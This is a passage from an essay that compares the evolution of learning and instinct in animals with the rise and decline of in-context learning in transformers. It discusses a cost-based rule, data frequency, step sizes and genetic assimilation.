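| Four labels per character, 90% bursty | 0.25 | 0.9 | Context | Learned even more strongly in context |
| New labels in every sequence | Chance | 1 | Context | Learned in context, sometimes very slowly |

The last row is the easiest case for the theory. In *Softmax ≥ Linear* (2025), every context had its own rule for assigning labels, so training on 200,000 batches of 2,048 contexts used about 410 million rules, far too many to store. When the researchers instead let networks solve the task either by storing rules or by working them out from context, accuracy on contexts with new rules rose and then slowly fell.

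The first row turns on cost. Storing can have a cost too, so the rule needs one cost for using the context, c_L, and one for storing, c_W:

V(q − p) > c_L − c_W

When p and q are both 1, the left side is zero and the strategy with the lower cost wins. A transformer does the same arithmetic whether or not it uses its context, so it has no equivalent of the energy a brain consumes. Longer contexts do take more computing, and Singh and colleagues note that a designer could use a fixed budget for either longer contexts or a larger model, but the training loss doesn't include that computing. The loss does increase when imperfect matching makes a network give slightly less than full probability to an answer it copies. This increase is the best candidate for c_L, and it would explain why the stored answers eventually won in 2023.

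Two of the remedies that made in-context learning persist fit the same account. Exact copies of the query brought c_L close to zero, and a penalty on large weights raised c_W. This is weaker support than a prediction would be, because nobody measured c_L or c_W independently of the results.

Ku and colleagues' networks kept preferring a context that was always right, even when labels were permanent, which the researchers see as a departure from biology. They suggest that in-context learning may take almost no resources to maintain, or that 1,623 labels are too hard to learn. The second explanation is more likely. Over their 50,000 training steps, each character was the query about 3,900 times, compared with about a million times in the 2023 experiments, where in-context learning did fade. The networks and tasks also differed, so only a longer run of the same experiment would show which explanation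 is right.

The second row of the table clearly fails if p describes the data. The stored answer would always be right, but an untrained network has no stored answers, so its p starts no better than chance. Instead, p should measure how often the weights are right at a given moment, which depends on how fast training can store answers in them.

This also explains the results with changing labels. In the long run, each character in Ku and colleagues' task has either label half the time, so p is 0.5 unless labels are permanent, and the rule favors the context whenever the context is right more than half the time. A network that perfectly remembered the last label it saw for each character would do much better than 0.5. If queries were spread evenly, it would be right about 80% of the time at a stability of 0.95, 94% at 0.99 and 99% at 0.999. The real networks relied on their weights only when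 labels were close to permanent, so their memory was evidently far from perfect. A population that adapts too slowly to track its environment has the same problem.

For Zipfian data, p is again 1 for every character in principle, but the network stores common characters long before rare ones. Dridi and Lehmann's model can't produce this split because all its stimuli are equally common. If they weren't, an animal with few slots would do best to inherit responses to the most common stimuli and learn the rest. At a Zipf exponent of 1, storing only the most common tenth of 12,800 characters covers 77% of queries. A network short of either room or time should store common items and use the context for rare ones, but given very long training, one that lacks only time will eventually store the rare items too. In the 2023 experiments, an exponent of 1 delayed the decline of in-context learning without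 preventing it, which favors the explanation based on time.

### Why the context often comes first

The rule compares strategies that already exist, so it can't predict which one develops first. The model by Rago and colleagues, in which plasticity evolved after each environmental change and then shrank, is a closer biological parallel. There, too, the flexible solution came first because small changes toward it brought benefits sooner.

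Ku and colleagues propose that a transformer first adopts whichever strategy is easier to learn. They measured difficulty by training networks on data that only one strategy could solve and adding up the loss over the whole run. For handwritten characters, using the context was easier. For sine curves, it was easier to store information in the weights, since one rough average curve is simple to store and fitting a new curve to ten examples is a complicated computation. Networks started with the easier strategy in both cases. On moderately stable sine curves, they relied on their weights at first and on the context only later.

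The measure nearly restates the result, since a strategy that networks learn quickly will have a small total loss. Another experiment is better evidence because it directly changed how hard it was to memorize. Ku and colleagues cut the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, which reduced the average number of random queries needed to see every character at least once from about 13,000 to about 520. With 100 characters, the networks began by using their weights instead of the context.

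Those networks later switched to using the context, which is odd because the context was right only 95% of the time. Stored answers could have been right more than 99% of the time, since a label lasted 2,000 steps on average and each character came up more than once per step. One possible reason for the switch is that the size of the training steps shrank towards zero during the run, as is common practice, so the weights could no longer follow the changing labels late in training. Keeping the step size constant would test this explanation. In evolution, a rough equivalent of weights that can no longer follow the labels is a population that has run out of genetic variation.

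### Where training is unlike evolution

Selection and gradient descent are less different in direction than they seem. Evolutionary biologists often describe how a population's average traits, z, respond to selection with the equation

Δz = G∇ln w

where w is average fitness and G is the genetic variation available for each trait. This has the same form as the training update, with G in place of the step size. But if a population has no variation in some trait, that part of G is zero and selection can't change the trait, however useful the change would be. Mery and Kawecki suspected that something like this held back their pineapple flies. Gradient descent needs no such supply of variants.

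Learners and non-learners can coexist in an evolving population, and a lineage can hedge its bets. A single transformer can only combine strategies within itself, for instance by using its weights for some inputs and its context for others. Competition between animals is also relative, so one type can spread because the others do badly, whereas a network's loss doesn't depend on how other networks perform.

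Evolutionary fitness and training loss are both strongly affected by rare, severe failures, which the simple rule misses. Growth multiplies across generations, so occasional disasters can greatly reduce a lineage's long-run growth, and the logarithm in the training loss heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Suppose there are two labels and the stored one is right 90% of the time. A network that gives it a probability of 99% has an average loss of 0.47, while one that gives it 90% has a loss of 0.33. Relying completely on a stored answer that is usually right can therefore do more harm than its accuracy suggests.

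Evolution and training differ most in the scale of their storage and repetition. A fruit fly's genome has roughly 180 million letters, or about 45 megabytes at two bits each, and much of it has nothing to do with behavior. A language model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. Neither figure measures usable memory, but the gap suggests that limited inherited storage is a much stronger reason for selection to favor learning in flies than in transformers. The Basel flies' record covers 51 generations, whereas the 2023 networks trained for up to 50 million steps on the same characters. Few animals face an environment that repeats so exactly for so long, and this repetition allows memorizing to catch up.

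Evolution and training also have different starting points. Wang points out that deep networks usually begin with random weights and weak built-in expectations, while animals already have a great deal of useful structure. A transformer has to build both the stored answers and the ability to learn, so the time each takes to build matters more.

### Is the loss of in-context learning a form of assimilation?

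Ku and colleagues compare the decline of in-context learning with an experiment by Conrad Waddington on genetic assimilation. Waddington exposed fruit fly pupae to a heat shock, after which some developed wings without the usual cross-veins. He bred only from those flies over many generations, and eventually the trait appeared without heat shock. Similarly, a transformer at first depends on its context but comes to answer from its weights during training.

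*Evolutionary Le Chatelier's Principle* (2026) treats assimilation as a fast plastic response followed by slower genetic change, and the 2023 results follow the same sequence. The pressure may be similar too. Waddington kept selecting flies that showed the trait, which favored genes that made it appear more readily. The training loss likewise keeps rewarding greater certainty even once all the answers are correct.

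The two cases differ, though, in what replaces the flexible response. Waddington's flies no longer needed the heat shock, but the small network that Singh and colleagues analyzed in 2025 still needed its context to supply the candidate labels, a strategy called context-constrained in-weights learning. Dridi and Lehmann would call this innate plasticity, and the result supports their view that theorists should compare learning with a set of stored responses rather than with a single fixed action.

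The network also loses more than an animal does when a learned behavior becomes instinctive. If birds evolved an instinct for opening one kind of nut, they could still learn about other foods. When in-context learning fades, the network can no longer use its context to label characters it has never seen. The populations in Kozielska and Weissing's simulations that stopped learning when their environment rarely changed are a closer match, because they lost a general ability.

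The comparison holds least well for the Baldwin effect. Le describes a long dispute over whether plasticity directs genetic change or only allows a population to survive while selection directs it. Either way, learning helps the instinct to evolve. According to *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, learning can make the behavior in Hinton and Nowlan's model several orders of magnitude more likely to become innate. Ku and colleagues ask whether early in-context learning similarly helps a transformer to acquire stored solutions. The 2025 experiments suggest that it doesn't, at least in that small network. When the researchers blocked in-context learning, the stored strategy still developed almost as usual.

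In Hinton and Nowlan's model, learning helps evolution find the instinct, which is hard to find because a partly correct version gives no benefit without learning. In the transformer, the help went the other way, if anything, since a network that was learning to answer from its weights also built a layer that in-context learning needs. This makes sense because every stored label in the labeling task lowers the loss a little, while using the context requires several parts to work together.

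Turnbull and Simon's account raises a more basic objection, that training may not replace one strategy with another. They studied kernel machines, which make predictions by comparing a new input with past examples under a fixed measure of similarity, and so can't develop new internal circuits. With 16 training tasks, the kernel machine first learned the average task, then something close to the general solution, and finally the memorizing solution. The general solution was roughly the memorizing one without its finer details. On this view, in-context learning fades as the model learns those details. Wurgaft and colleagues found that in-context learning also rose and declined in a one-layer transformer that never formed induction heads, so competition between the particular circuits in the labeling task can't be the general cause.

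The kernel account covers regression, where both solutions use the context in similar ways. In the labeling task, the two strategies used different parts of the first layer, which looks more like one trait replacing another. So how well the comparison with assimilation holds may depend on the task.
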